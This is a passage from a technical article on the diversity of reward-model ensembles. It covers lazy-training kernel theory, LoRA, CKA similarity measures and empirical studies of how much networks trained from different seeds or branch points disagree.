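|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), the training pair | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 and 0.1 | 1 and 1.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.2 |

In every row, the two members disagree exactly as much after training as before. Training can also remove a difference. For example, a member that starts from (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) already has a margin of 0.4 on the training pair, so it moves only 0.8 times (1, 1, 0) and ends at (1.1, 0.9, 0.2), the same weights as the second member. Gradient descent removes starting differences along the directions in the training data and keeps all the others. More generally, Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that under squared loss it ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. When members share their gradients,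 training never increases the distance between their weights.

The two members in this example also share an error. Suppose the first feature is accuracy, the second is length, and people care only about accuracy. The preferred response happened to be both more accurate and longer, so the members end up with weights of 1 and 0.9 on length, and both overrate long responses. Adding more members initialised near zero repeats the error, and the difference of 0.1 between the original two length weights gives little warning of it.

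### What the preference loss changes

Reward models instead train on the Bradley-Terry loss, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes as logistic regression on reward differences. For each pair, the gradient step becomes $\eta\,\sigma(-f(x_i))\,\nabla f(x_i)$, where $f(x_i)$ is the margin of the chosen response. This step has the same direction as under squared loss and differs only in size. The two members in the linear example therefore still disagree by 0.2 on (1, −1, 0), however long they train.

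The log loss changes the end point of training. It keeps falling as the margin grows, so if the model can rank all the training pairs correctly, its weights grow without limit and their size depends on when training stops. The inherited disagreement stays at 0.2 while the learned margins grow, so it matters less and less. Conflicting labels prevent this growth. If 88% of people prefer the first response of a pair, the loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of 2, because $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. The target margin in the example can represent a preference of that strength.

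The closed formula no longer applies exactly, and the guarantees behind it are weaker. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) proves that a model with a large enough output scale stays close to its linear approximation for any fixed training time, under any smooth loss. But for losses other than the squared loss, the constants in the bound can grow exponentially with training time. The paper's results for unlimited training require a strongly convex loss, meaning one whose curvature never drops below some positive value. The log loss does not qualify because it flattens out at large margins. Reward-model training usually stops early, so the fixed-time result is the relevant one.

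### When training is lazy

Any smooth model is close to its linear approximation for the first few steps. Chizat and colleagues call training lazy when the two stay close until it stops. For squared loss, a sufficient condition is that

$$\kappa = \|f_0 - y\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f\|}{\|Df\|^2} \ll 1$$

where $Df$ is the gradient at the start and $D^2f$ is its rate of change. Training is lazy when the outputs have a short way to go, or when the gradients are large enough to get them there before the gradients themselves change much.

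The one-weight model $f(w) = s(w^2 - 1)$, with a start at $w = 1$ and a target of 2, shows how this works. Here $\kappa = 1/s$, and training ends at $w = \sqrt{1 + 2/s}$. With $s = 1$, the weight rises to 1.73 and the kernel, which is the squared slope $(2sw)^2$, triples. With $s = 100$, the weight rises only to 1.01 and the kernel grows by 2%. Only the model with $s = 100$ is lazy, although both have the same form and fit the same target.

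This is why Chizat and colleagues attribute laziness to scale instead of width. Very wide networks are often lazy because the usual way of scaling their initial weights makes $\kappa$ small. A finetuned model can instead be lazy because its pretrained features already suit the task, so its weights need to move only a little.

### Finetuning from one pretrained model

The new scoring layer is often a small linear layer on top of the last hidden state, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Let $h(x)$ be the difference between the hidden states of the two responses, and $v$ the weights of the new scoring layer. At the start,

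$$f_0(x) = v\cdot h(x), \qquad K(x,x') = h(x)\cdot h(x') + v^\top M(x,x')\,v$$

The first term of the kernel comes from training the scoring layer and is the same for every member. The second comes from training the pretrained weights. Its matrix $M$, which contains the derivatives of the hidden states, is also shared, and only $v$ depends on the seed. Halving $v$ halves the starting margins and cuts the seed-dependent part of the kernel to a quarter, so a scoring layer with small weights makes both $f_0$ and $K$ nearly the same for every member.

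A scoring layer counts as small if its initial scores are small compared with a typical margin. If the hidden state has 2,048 values of typical size 1 and the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the initial scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is not small. If the weights' standard deviation is 0.001 instead, that of the scores is about 0.05.

Starting with a very small scoring layer also makes training less lazy, because $v$ must grow many times larger and the second part of the kernel grows with it, but this alone does not make the members diverse. If $v$ starts at zero, the members start out identical, and with the same data order and no dropout they stay identical throughout training, lazy or not. If the members start slightly apart, lazy training keeps the gap small, whereas nonlinear training can widen it.

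*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) uses this recipe with full finetuning, and notes that the weights of every layer will tend to differ between members by the end of training. By the argument above, those differences need not change the scores much. The method also trains each member on a random half of the preference data, which adds a second source of variety by changing $X$ and $y$.

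In one design, the kernel is identical for every member. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) puts ten scoring layers on a single copy of Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model. Each member has 2,048 trainable weights, for a total of 20,480. Each member's score is linear in its trainable weights, so the expansion is exact at any distance from the start. Only the initial $v$ and incomplete training can make the members differ.

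#### Data order

If training runs until the model fits every target, the order of the data does not affect the final weights. Whatever the order, each step adds a multiple of some training pair's gradient to the weights, and only one set of weights reachable this way fits every target. After a single pass, the order can still matter.

We can add a second preference to the linear example, with feature difference (1, 0, 0) and a target margin of 2, and let each step fit its pair exactly. Starting from zero, a member trained on the pairs in the original order moves to (1, 1, 0) and then to (2, 1, 0). A member trained on them in reverse moves to (2, 0, 0) and stays there, because those weights fit both pairs. On the unseen difference (0, 1, 0), the two members have margins of 1 and 0 after one pass. Their disagreement then halves with each pass, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

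Reward models often train for only a few passes over the data, so the order of the examples can still affect the result. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data, settings and number of epochs, and found that their scores for the same answer about who created Superman varied widely. They name stochastic training with few epochs as one cause. However, the score of a single response includes the arbitrary constant $C(x)$, so some of this variation may not affect how a member ranks responses.

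#### LoRA

Since LoRA members begin as the same network beneath the scoring layer, a common scoring layer gives them exactly the same $f_0$, and the seed acts through the random matrix $A$. At the start only $B$ has a gradient, which is the ordinary weight gradient $G(x)$ multiplied by $A^\top$. For one adapted layer, the kernel is therefore

$$K_{\text{LoRA}}(x,x') = \mathrm{tr}\big(G(x)\,A^\top A\,G(x')^\top\big)$$

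up to a constant. If $A^\top A$ were the identity matrix, this would be the kernel of full finetuning. With rank $r$ and independent normal entries of variance $1/r$, $A^\top A$ equals the identity on average but varies around it.

The effect can be large at rank 1, as the linear example shows. Let $w = bA$, where $A$ is a random row of three numbers and only the single number $b$ trains. A member with $A = (1, 0, 1)$ fits the original preference at $w = (2, 0, 2)$, and one with $A = (0, 1, 1)$ fits it at $w = (0, 2, 2)$. Both start as the zero function and reach a margin of 2 on the training pair, but their margins on (1, −1, 0) are 2 and −2. They disagree there because $A$ limits the directions in which each member can learn.

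Real LoRA ensembles are much further from this extreme. For one layer, the kernel value of a pair with itself varies between seeds by a relative standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{2/r}$, or 50% at rank 8. If 48 adapted matrices contribute equally, averaging reduces this to at most 7%. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that if full finetuning is lazy, LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full finetuning with high probability. (They initialise $B$ randomly and $A$ to zero, which swaps the roles of the two matrices.) Raising the rank therefore makes LoRA members with different seeds more alike. Zhai and colleagues report that randomly initialised LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspect that the members were too homogeneous.

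### Networks trained from scratch

Networks trained from scratch start with random weights in every layer, so $f_0$ varies freely between members. At infinite width the kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the architecture and the scale of the initial weights, which leaves $f_0$ as the sole source of variation. At finite width the kernel varies as well. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the variance between members into these parts:

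- The variance from the starting function, with the kernel held at its average.
- The variance from the kernel alone, which remains even if every member starts as the zero function.
- The variance from the interaction of the two, plus a covariance term.

As width grows, the first part approaches a fixed value, the others shrink in proportion to 1/width, and the error of the whole approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/width². Kobayashi and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer and argue it informally for deeper networks. Ensembles of 100 networks trained on small subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) followed the predicted rates at several depths.

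They also separated the two sources of noise in ordinary, nonlinear training. To keep only the kernel noise, they subtracted each network's starting function from its output. To keep only the function noise, they gave every member the same initial weights, subtracted the shared starting function, and added the output of its own untrained random network. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ensembles of ten convolutional networks reached an accuracy of 39.7% with both sources, 37.5% with only kernel noise and 30.5% with only function noise. These changes may also affect how well each member performs, so the gaps do not measure diversity alone. When the researchers trained a large modern network to almost zero loss, the noise source still affected how well an ensemble detected unfamiliar images, although they don't claim that the theory's assumptions hold there.

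The members of Kobayashi and colleagues' function-noise ensemble all start from the same weights, as in a finetune ensemble. They need added random networks to make them differ, and a finetune ensemble has nothing comparable except its scoring layers. Data order did not replace those networks as a source of variation, since the study found no significant difference between full-batch and stochastic gradient descent with 1,000 training images.

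| How the members train | Starting function $f_0$ | Kernel $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Varies in every layer | Varies, less in wider networks |
| Full finetuning of one pretrained model | Varies through the scoring layer | Partly common, partly dependent on the scoring layer |
| LoRA with a common scoring layer | Identical | Varies through $A$, less at higher rank |
| Scoring layer only, on a frozen model | Varies through the scoring layer | Identical |

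A pretrain ensemble is closer to the first row, because its members start preference training with different features and therefore different kernels. This fits the finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that pretrain ensembles are more diverse than finetune ensembles.

### What averaging over seeds converges to

Even when different seeds produce different members, averaging them may add little that a larger model would not. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) studies random-feature models, which compute a set of random functions of the input and train only the weights that combine them. Each ensemble member draws its own random functions but trains on the same data. If the members have more features than training points and fit the data exactly, the average of infinitely many members equals the prediction of one infinitely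 wide model at every input. With a small penalty on the weights, the difference between the two grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

The ensemble average converges to $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y$, where $K$ is the kernel of the infinitely wide model. Adding more seeds cannot remove any error in this limit, because all members share it.

The variance between members equals the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model, so it measures how much a prediction would change with more capacity. When the features are normally distributed, the variance is proportional to $1/(D - N - 1)$ for $D$ features and $N$ training points. With 100 training points, going from 201 to 401 features cuts the variance to a third, even though the members have learned nothing new from the data. For normally distributed features, the variance also matches a standard Bayesian measure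 of uncertainty, up to a factor, but Dern and colleagues show that the match can fail for more realistic features.

The theorem covers random-feature models under squared loss, but real networks also train their features. Dern and colleagues still found a similar result in experiments on 12,000 records of Californian house prices, where ensembles of three-layer neural networks had nearly the same test error as single larger networks with the same total number of weights.

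### Does finetuning follow the kernel?

Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million weights. They used 16 or 64 training examples per label and five random training sets per task. They rephrased each task as filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" for the sentiment of a review. For each run, they checked whether a kernel predictor reached at least 90% of the finetuned model's performance, whether the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from finetuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same during training.

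Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed all three tests. The kernel predictor did about as well as finetuning on 12 tasks, but on some of these the linear approximation missed too much of the improvement. The table shows accuracy (%) on five tasks with 64 examples per label.

| Task | Finetuned model | Kernel predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (CR) | 94.3 | 93.7 |
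| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| The same, across varied genres (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |

Malladi and colleagues trace the failures to unnatural prompts. The TREC prompt was just a colon, and the MNLI and SNLI prompts could produce ungrammatical sentences. When a prompt made the task resemble pretraining, the model started close to a solution and needed only a small change, which is also the condition for laziness in their theorem.

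Reward models do not meet that condition, because a new scoring layer starts with random weights and its first scores carry no information about preferences. Malladi and colleagues state that their theorem excludes such layers. When they used a new output layer instead of a prompt, the kernel predictor fell behind finetuning by up to 16 percentage points, on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3, even though they trained the new layer on its own first, which should have helped. The training sets were tiny compared with the tens of thousands of comparisons behind a typical reward model, and the test for linearity was lenient, requiring only half of the improvement. The eight successes are therefore weaker evidence about reward models than the result for new output layers.

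Recent papers on LoRA often state more confidently that finetuning is lazy. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) builds its method on the linear approximation and cites empirical support for it in pretrained language models. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) likewise relies on observations that finetuning stays in the kernel regime. However, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured how close the approximation is in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They argue that a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights can make finetuning lazy, but that it is not automatically so.

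RoBERTa-base was finetuned with rank-8 LoRA, and its outputs were compared with those of the linear approximation. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, a penalty of strength 10 reduced the distance the weights moved from 0.96 to 0.35 and the gap in outputs from 1.47 to 1.12, with almost no loss of accuracy. On SST-2, the same penalty reduced the distance from 2.52 to 0.34, but the gap only fell from 2.79 to 2.30. A weak penalty of 0.1 reduced the distance to 1.59 but increased the gap to 3.40. Staying near the pretrained weights therefore helps, though much less reliably than the bounds suggest, and a substantial gap remained in every run. The theory behind the penalty also assumes squared loss, while the experiments used cross-entropy.

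Great width alone doesn't guarantee that a trained network will match the kernel prediction in practice. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, trained networks with 10,000 units per hidden layer on simulated data and compared them with kernel regression. The networks' prediction error was about three times as large (0.207 against 0.063 for one hidden layer). Adding a second hidden layer cut the networks' error by 7% but barely changed the matching kernel's. The simulation favoured the kernel, since the data came from a random process defined by that same kernel, and the networks may not have trained long enough to converge.

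### The feature-learning objection

The deeper objection is that lazy training leaves out much of what makes neural networks useful. With a fixed kernel, a network can only reweight the features it had at the start. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse when trained in the lazy regime, sometimes no better than classical linear methods, and they think lazy training probably doesn't explain the success of neural networks on hard tasks. Misiakiewicz and Montanari devote their last lecture to the same limitation. Lazy networks fail on ridge functions, which depend on the input only through a single direction, while networks that can change their features can find that direction.

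When a reward model learns new features, its kernel changes during training, so the closed formula no longer gives its final scores. The ensemble members may well still learn the same new features, including the same mistaken ones, because they start from the same pretrained features and adapt them to the same preferences. Feature learning adds diversity only if it amplifies the small differences in the scoring layer, the matrix $A$, the data order or dropout. The lazy theory rules out most of this amplification by assumption, so measuring it requires trained networks.

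## Measurements of how alike networks from different seeds are

The lazy theory does not determine how far training amplifies the small differences between seeds, so researchers have measured this on trained networks. Studies that compared internal activations mostly found the networks alike, but studies that compared predictions found large differences. Nearly all of the early work used networks trained from random weights, whereas reward models almost always start from a shared pretrained model. Recent measurements on language models show how much this shared start reduces diversity.

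### Comparing activations

To compare two networks at some layer, researchers feed both the same $n$ inputs and record the values of the layer's units. This gives a matrix $X$ for one network and $Y$ for the other, each with $n$ rows and one column per unit. Comparing the matrices column by column doesn't work, because unit 5 in one network has no special relation to unit 5 in the other. Reordering a layer's units, along with the weights applied to them, doesn't change the network's output.

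Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by comparing inputs instead of units. The matrix $XX^\top$ lists how similar each pair of inputs is in one network's activations, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the other. CKA measures how well the two lists match. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare networks. After subtracting each unit's mean, the linear version is

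$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

CKA stays the same when the activations are rotated, which includes any reordering of the units, or when they are all multiplied by the same number. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons for letting it change when some directions are stretched more than others. First, gradient descent learns faster along directions in which the activations vary more, so the size of a direction affects training. Second, they prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, an index unchanged by every invertible linear transformation gives the same value for any two representations of full rank. A reward model's hidden state can have 2,048 values, so such an index would need more than 2,048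 inputs to tell these representations apart.

### What CKA can miss

Two reward models can give uncorrelated scores even when the CKA between their last hidden states is almost 1, because each model computes its score from a single direction of that state. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units. In both networks, unit 1 tracks the length of the response and has a standard deviation of 10. Unit 2 has a standard deviation of 1 and tracks accuracy in one network and politeness in the other. If length, accuracy and politeness are uncorrelated, the CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. But if each model computes its score from unit 2 alone, the two models' scores are uncorrelated.

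CKA can also be low between two networks that give identical scores. Suppose we divide unit 1 of one of these networks by 10, multiply unit 2 by 10, and scale the scoring layer's weights by the inverse factors. Every score stays the same, but the CKA between the original and rescaled networks is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. Kornblith and colleagues state the general rule that, for any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $X$ by $XA$ and the next layer's weights $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the output unchanged.

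Two networks can have a CKA of 1 and still rank responses in opposite orders, because the sign flip described earlier reverses every ranking without changing the hidden states from which CKA is computed.

Trained networks are rarely this extreme, but the same weakness affects them. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) points out that linear CKA depends on the singular values of both representations, so the directions with the most variance count the most. CKA is also sensitive to architecture. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), recurrent networks compared by similarity clustered by architecture on all three tasks studied. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) notes that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types. Sensitivity to architecture matters little for reward-model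 ensembles, whose members usually have the same architecture.

In a small experiment, *Agent Embeddings* (2018) compared networks that had learned to balance a pole on a cart. The successful networks had relatively similar internal representations but chose different actions at the same moments. Their actions could differ because pushing left, right, left, right may keep a pole up as well as pushing right, left, right, left.

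### Early comparisons across seeds

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), the best-known early study, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers on ImageNet from different random initialisations. All four had accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. The researchers matched each unit in one network to the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most. In the first layer, the best-matched units had correlations near 1 and the worst-matched only about 0.3. Some features therefore appeared in every network, while others seemed specific to one.

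Some units may match poorly only because the networks divide the same representation among their units differently. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent human faces and another five, so one unit would have no match even though both networks represent the same thing. They found that groups of units often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace in different networks, although the individual units did not correspond. One-to-one matches were closest in the first convolutional layer and weakest in the fourth of five.

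Kornblith and colleagues compared whole layers rather than single units. Using centred kernel alignment (CKA), they could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different initialisations, which earlier indexes had failed to do. Wider networks learned more similar representations. Early layers were similar even between networks trained on different datasets, but later layers were not.

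Later work has not overturned these findings but has narrowed their interpretation. Kornblith and colleagues had already observed that networks from different seeds share their largest principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. These directions dominate CKA, so a high value mainly confirms that the networks share their strongest features. An ensemble can still gain from differences in the weaker features.

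### Comparing predictions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared what the networks predict. Their basic measure is the share of inputs to which two networks give different labels:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_n;\theta_1) \neq f(x_n;\theta_2)\big]$$

This is the multi-class version of the prediction disagreement described earlier. Weaker networks have more opportunity to disagree, so $d$ is divided by the error rate $1-a$, where $a$ is the accuracy of the network being compared.

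"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" reports experiments with three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Networks from different initialisations had almost orthogonal weight vectors, and their predictions differed far more than those of checkpoints from one training run. Reordering a network's units can produce orthogonal weights without changing its function, but the difference in predictions shows that the networks computed different functions. The results held across architectures, and the gap between separate runs and variations on a single run was larger for harder datasets and stronger networks.

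The gap between separate training runs and variants of a single run is clearest on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each member's predicted probabilities with the members' average and is zero if all of them agree. The divergence was 0.384 for separate training runs, 0.153 for checkpoints from a single run, and 0.155 for random steps away from one trained network. Sampling weights from a normal distribution fitted to the end of one run gave between 0.034 and 0.087, depending on the type of normal distribution.

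They also worked out how large the disagreement would be if two networks' mistakes were unrelated. With $C$ possible labels and accuracies $a$ and $a^*$, it is

$$d = a(1-a^*) + a^*(1-a) + (1-a)(1-a^*)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

Two networks with 90% accuracy on a ten-label task would disagree on 18.9% of examples if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels. Dividing by the error rate gives 1.89. Separately initialised networks disagreed less than this, so even networks trained from scratch share some errors.

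The formula becomes simpler for reward models, which choose between two responses. The last term vanishes when $C=2$, and for two models with the same accuracy one can add the correlation $\rho$ between their mistakes:

$$d = 2a(1-a)(1-\rho)$$

Two reward models with 70% accuracy disagree on 42% of pairs if their mistakes are independent, on about 34% if the correlation is 0.2, and on about 8% if it is 0.8. The correlation here is between whether each model is right on a pair, not between errors in their scores. With labelled pairs, one can use this relation to estimate how much two members' mistakes overlap from how often they disagree.

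### Why the two results differ

Differences in what they measured can explain why Kornblith and colleagues found similarity between networks while Fort and colleagues found diversity. The starting point can't explain it, because both groups studied networks trained from scratch, partly on the same photographs. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy agree on at least 80% of images even if they never make the same mistake, so a measure that averages over all inputs, as CKA does, is bound to show a lot of similarity between them. Dividing the disagreement by the error rate puts the weight on the mistakes, which an ensemble has to cancel.

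The starting point matters when networks share it. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained a network briefly, copied it, and continued training each copy with a different data order. The copies ended up in the same basin, meaning that their weights can be averaged without a large loss of accuracy. The table compares ensembles of five such copies with ensembles of five fully separate runs.

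| Dataset | Average separate network | Ensemble of copies | Ensemble of separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 73.4% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4% | 59.8% | 62.9% |

Sharing the first part of training reduced performance very little on the easy task and by two to three percentage points on the harder ones. But Lion and colleagues closed most of the gap by training networks in one basin to imitate members of a separately trained ensemble. A single basin therefore contains more diverse networks than ordinary training produces there. This is encouraging for diversity regularisation, although the method needed an existing diverse ensemble to imitate.

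### Language models with different pretraining seeds

The broadest evidence on language models comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measured the spread in open models and in character-level models that they trained themselves. In a family of models with $N$ parameters, the spread followed

$$\text{spread} \propto N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.08 \text{ to } 0.20$$

A tenfold increase in model size therefore cuts the spread by between 17% and 37%. The CKA results on wider networks also suggest that larger models disagree less.

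The avoidable loss that an ensemble cannot remove falls even faster than the spread, as in the earlier Pythia figures, so the spread makes up a growing share of the avoidable loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the same trend in all six series of models they fitted. The share's rate of growth is less certain because it depends on an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. Most of their ensembles still had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same total budget.

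Spread changed little after an early phase of training. It was several times higher on some specialised text, such as music notation, chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs. Fort and colleagues had also found that the advantage of separate runs grew on corrupted or unfamiliar images. This matters for reward models because optimisation pushes the policy towards unfamiliar responses, but more disagreement on those responses doesn't guarantee that at least one ensemble member is right.

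#### Initial weights and data order

Fort and colleagues varied the initial weights and the data order separately and found that both add diversity. The initial weights contributed more, though the data order mattered more at high learning rates than at low ones. In the character-level models, pairs that differed in both had only about 4% more spread than pairs that differed in initial weights alone.

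The same study also contains evidence that data order matters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of networks that shared their initial weights and the first 0.5% of training, then received the remaining data in different orders. At the five larger sizes, these pairs had 90% to 95% as much spread as fully separate runs. Different initial weights or different data orders can therefore each produce nearly all of the diversity alone, if the difference is introduced early enough. In a finetune ensemble, by contrast, the data orders differ only after a very long shared run.

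### When runs part late

To see how timing affects diversity, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained each model for $T = 200$ bytes of text per parameter and split off a copy after $b = 1$, 5, 25 or 125 bytes. The original and the copy then saw the same remaining text in different orders. The share of the spread lost, compared with a pair of separate runs, followed

$$\text{share lost} \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

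This is close to a square-root law, so a pair that shares a quarter of its training loses much more than a quarter of its diversity. The table compares the formula with measurements on models with 2.7 to 170 million parameters.

| Training in common | Share of spread lost, formula | Share of spread lost, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 5–10% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 12–17% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 30–34% |
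| 50% | 63% | no measurement |
| 62.5% | 70% | 62–75% |
| 90% | 82% | no measurement |
| 100% | 86% | 100%, since the models are identical |

(The formula fits results on recent web text, while the measured column comes from a held-out set of educational web pages. Fitting the formula to that second set gives nearly the same constants, 0.846 and 0.467.)

Losing this spread makes the ensemble worse. In a model with 2.8 million parameters, the members of a late-branching pair had the same average loss as those of a separate pair, 1.542 bits per byte. The spread was 0.007 for the late-branching pair and 0.030 for the separate pair, so combining the members reduced the loss to 1.535 and 1.512 respectively, with the late-branching pair gaining about a quarter as much.

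The correlation between two networks' final weights is a rough indicator of how alike the networks are. Originals and their copies had correlations of 0.37 to 0.58 when they split after 0.5% of training, and 0.94 to 0.97 when they split after 62.5%. Even with the later split, the largest model kept 38% of the spread of separate runs, so similar weights don't imply equally similar predictions.

#### LoRA pairs

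Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then froze the models at 125 bytes per parameter and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the remaining text, with different random matrices $A$ and different data orders. These pairs had a quarter to half the spread of pairs that continued full training from the same point, and 9% to 18% of the spread of separate runs.

| Model width | Full training from the same point | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank equal to half the width |
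|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 25% | 11% | 9% |
| 384 | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| 768 | 38% | 10% | 18% |

The table gives each pair's spread as a share of the spread between separate runs. A higher rank increased the spread in the wider models, although under the kernel argument for lazy training it should make members more alike. The comparison is imperfect because the adapters used a fresh optimiser and their own learning rate, and there was only one pair per rank and width. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the kernel argument for predicting the effect of rank.

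The LoRA ensembles also performed worse than a single model that continued with full training. Their low spread therefore means that the members shared most of their avoidable error, not that little of it remained.

### Can the law predict a finetune ensemble?

Preference finetuning could be treated as an extreme case of late branching. If a language model is pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and finetuned on comparisons containing 50 million tokens, $b/T$ is about 0.99998. The formula would then give a loss of 86%, leaving a finetune ensemble with 14% of the diversity of a pretrain ensemble.

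That figure means very little, because the formula also gives 86% when the members share all of their training and must be identical. The largest shared fraction in the data is 62.5%, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the formula fails at complete sharing. Between 62.5% and 100% sharing, the true curve has to rise from roughly 70% to 100%, but the shape of that rise has not been measured. A finetune ensemble is at the very top of this range, where the formula's error could be as large as the diversity it predicts.

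The fraction $b/T$ may also be the wrong quantity, because checks at intermediate training lengths suggested that the branching point and the total length matter separately. All the copies also branched before the learning rate started to fall, and they kept the optimiser's internal state, whereas preference finetuning usually starts from a finished model with a new optimiser and a much smaller learning rate.

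The task also changes. The copies kept predicting text, which they already did quite well, whereas a reward model has a new scoring layer and learns an objective that wasn't part of pretraining. A small number of preference pairs can therefore determine almost the whole scoring function, which could give seeds more influence than the share of training steps suggests. But finetuning is short, the members start with the same features, and LoRA limits how far those features can move, so the formula could be wrong in either direction.

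The ordering is safer to generalise. Separate runs have the most spread, followed by runs that split early, runs that split late, and LoRA pairs. How much diversity remains between real finetuned reward models has to be measured directly, which seed experiments on reward models do.

### Perturbing a single run

Late branching changes the data order for the rest of training, so it mixes a network's sensitivity to one disturbance with the effects of many later ones. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by copying a network, changing the copy's weights slightly, and training both on the same data in the same order. Any difference at the end must come from that one small change.

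The main measure is the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along the straight line between two networks' weights. In a 20-layer image classifier trained from random weights, changing a single weight before training was enough to create a barrier by the end. The same kind of change made after 0.5% of training had much less effect. Halfway through training, a change had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce a barrier. Reordering one network's units to match the other's did not remove the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, although a better matching method might have removed them.

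Pretrained image classifiers were far more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a network on CIFAR-100, finetuned it on CIFAR-10, and found no measurable barrier for changes of up to 1%. The weights of the two copies still drifted apart, ending at a distance of about 39 after a change of 0.001% and about 40 after a change of 1%. Distance between weights is thus a poor guide to whether finetuned networks differ in ways that matter.

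Language models behaved less predictably. When Kwok and colleagues finetuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of them. They saw a similar pattern in OLMo, an open model with about a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Longer pretraining can therefore make finetuning more sensitive to small disturbances, so more shared training may not always make members more alike. The two results don't directly conflict, because a barrier describes the loss between two sets of weights, while spread describes the two networks' predictions. But they are another reason to be cautious about extending the late-branching law.

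Kwok and colleagues also tested whether such disturbances help ensembles. They ensembled each original network with its altered copy and compared the pair's accuracy with an angle computed from CKA, which is zero when the two networks' representations match and grows as they become less similar. For image classifiers trained from scratch, pairs with a larger angle made better ensembles. They found no such trend for vision transformers pretrained on a large image collection and finetuned on CIFAR-100.

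The vision transformers are closer to reward models because both are finetuned transformers. Their representations evidently moved apart without improving the combined predictions, so a regulariser that pushes representations apart may not help an ensemble of finetuned models. The researchers suggest that the exception may be related to older findings that averaging networks' weights can work about as well as averaging their outputs, but they did not test this explanation.

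### Ensembles built from one pretrained model

Practitioners had run into the problem well before these measurements. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, compared ways to build ensembles for 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each. They finetuned up to 60 models per task and chose at most 15 for the ensemble. All the models in the table share one 50-layer architecture.

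| What differs between members | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a single model) | 70.6% |
| Data order and random image changes in finetuning | 74.9% |
| Finetuning hyperparameters | 75.6% |
| Pretraining seed | 76.5% |
| Pretraining seed or pretraining data | 76.8% |

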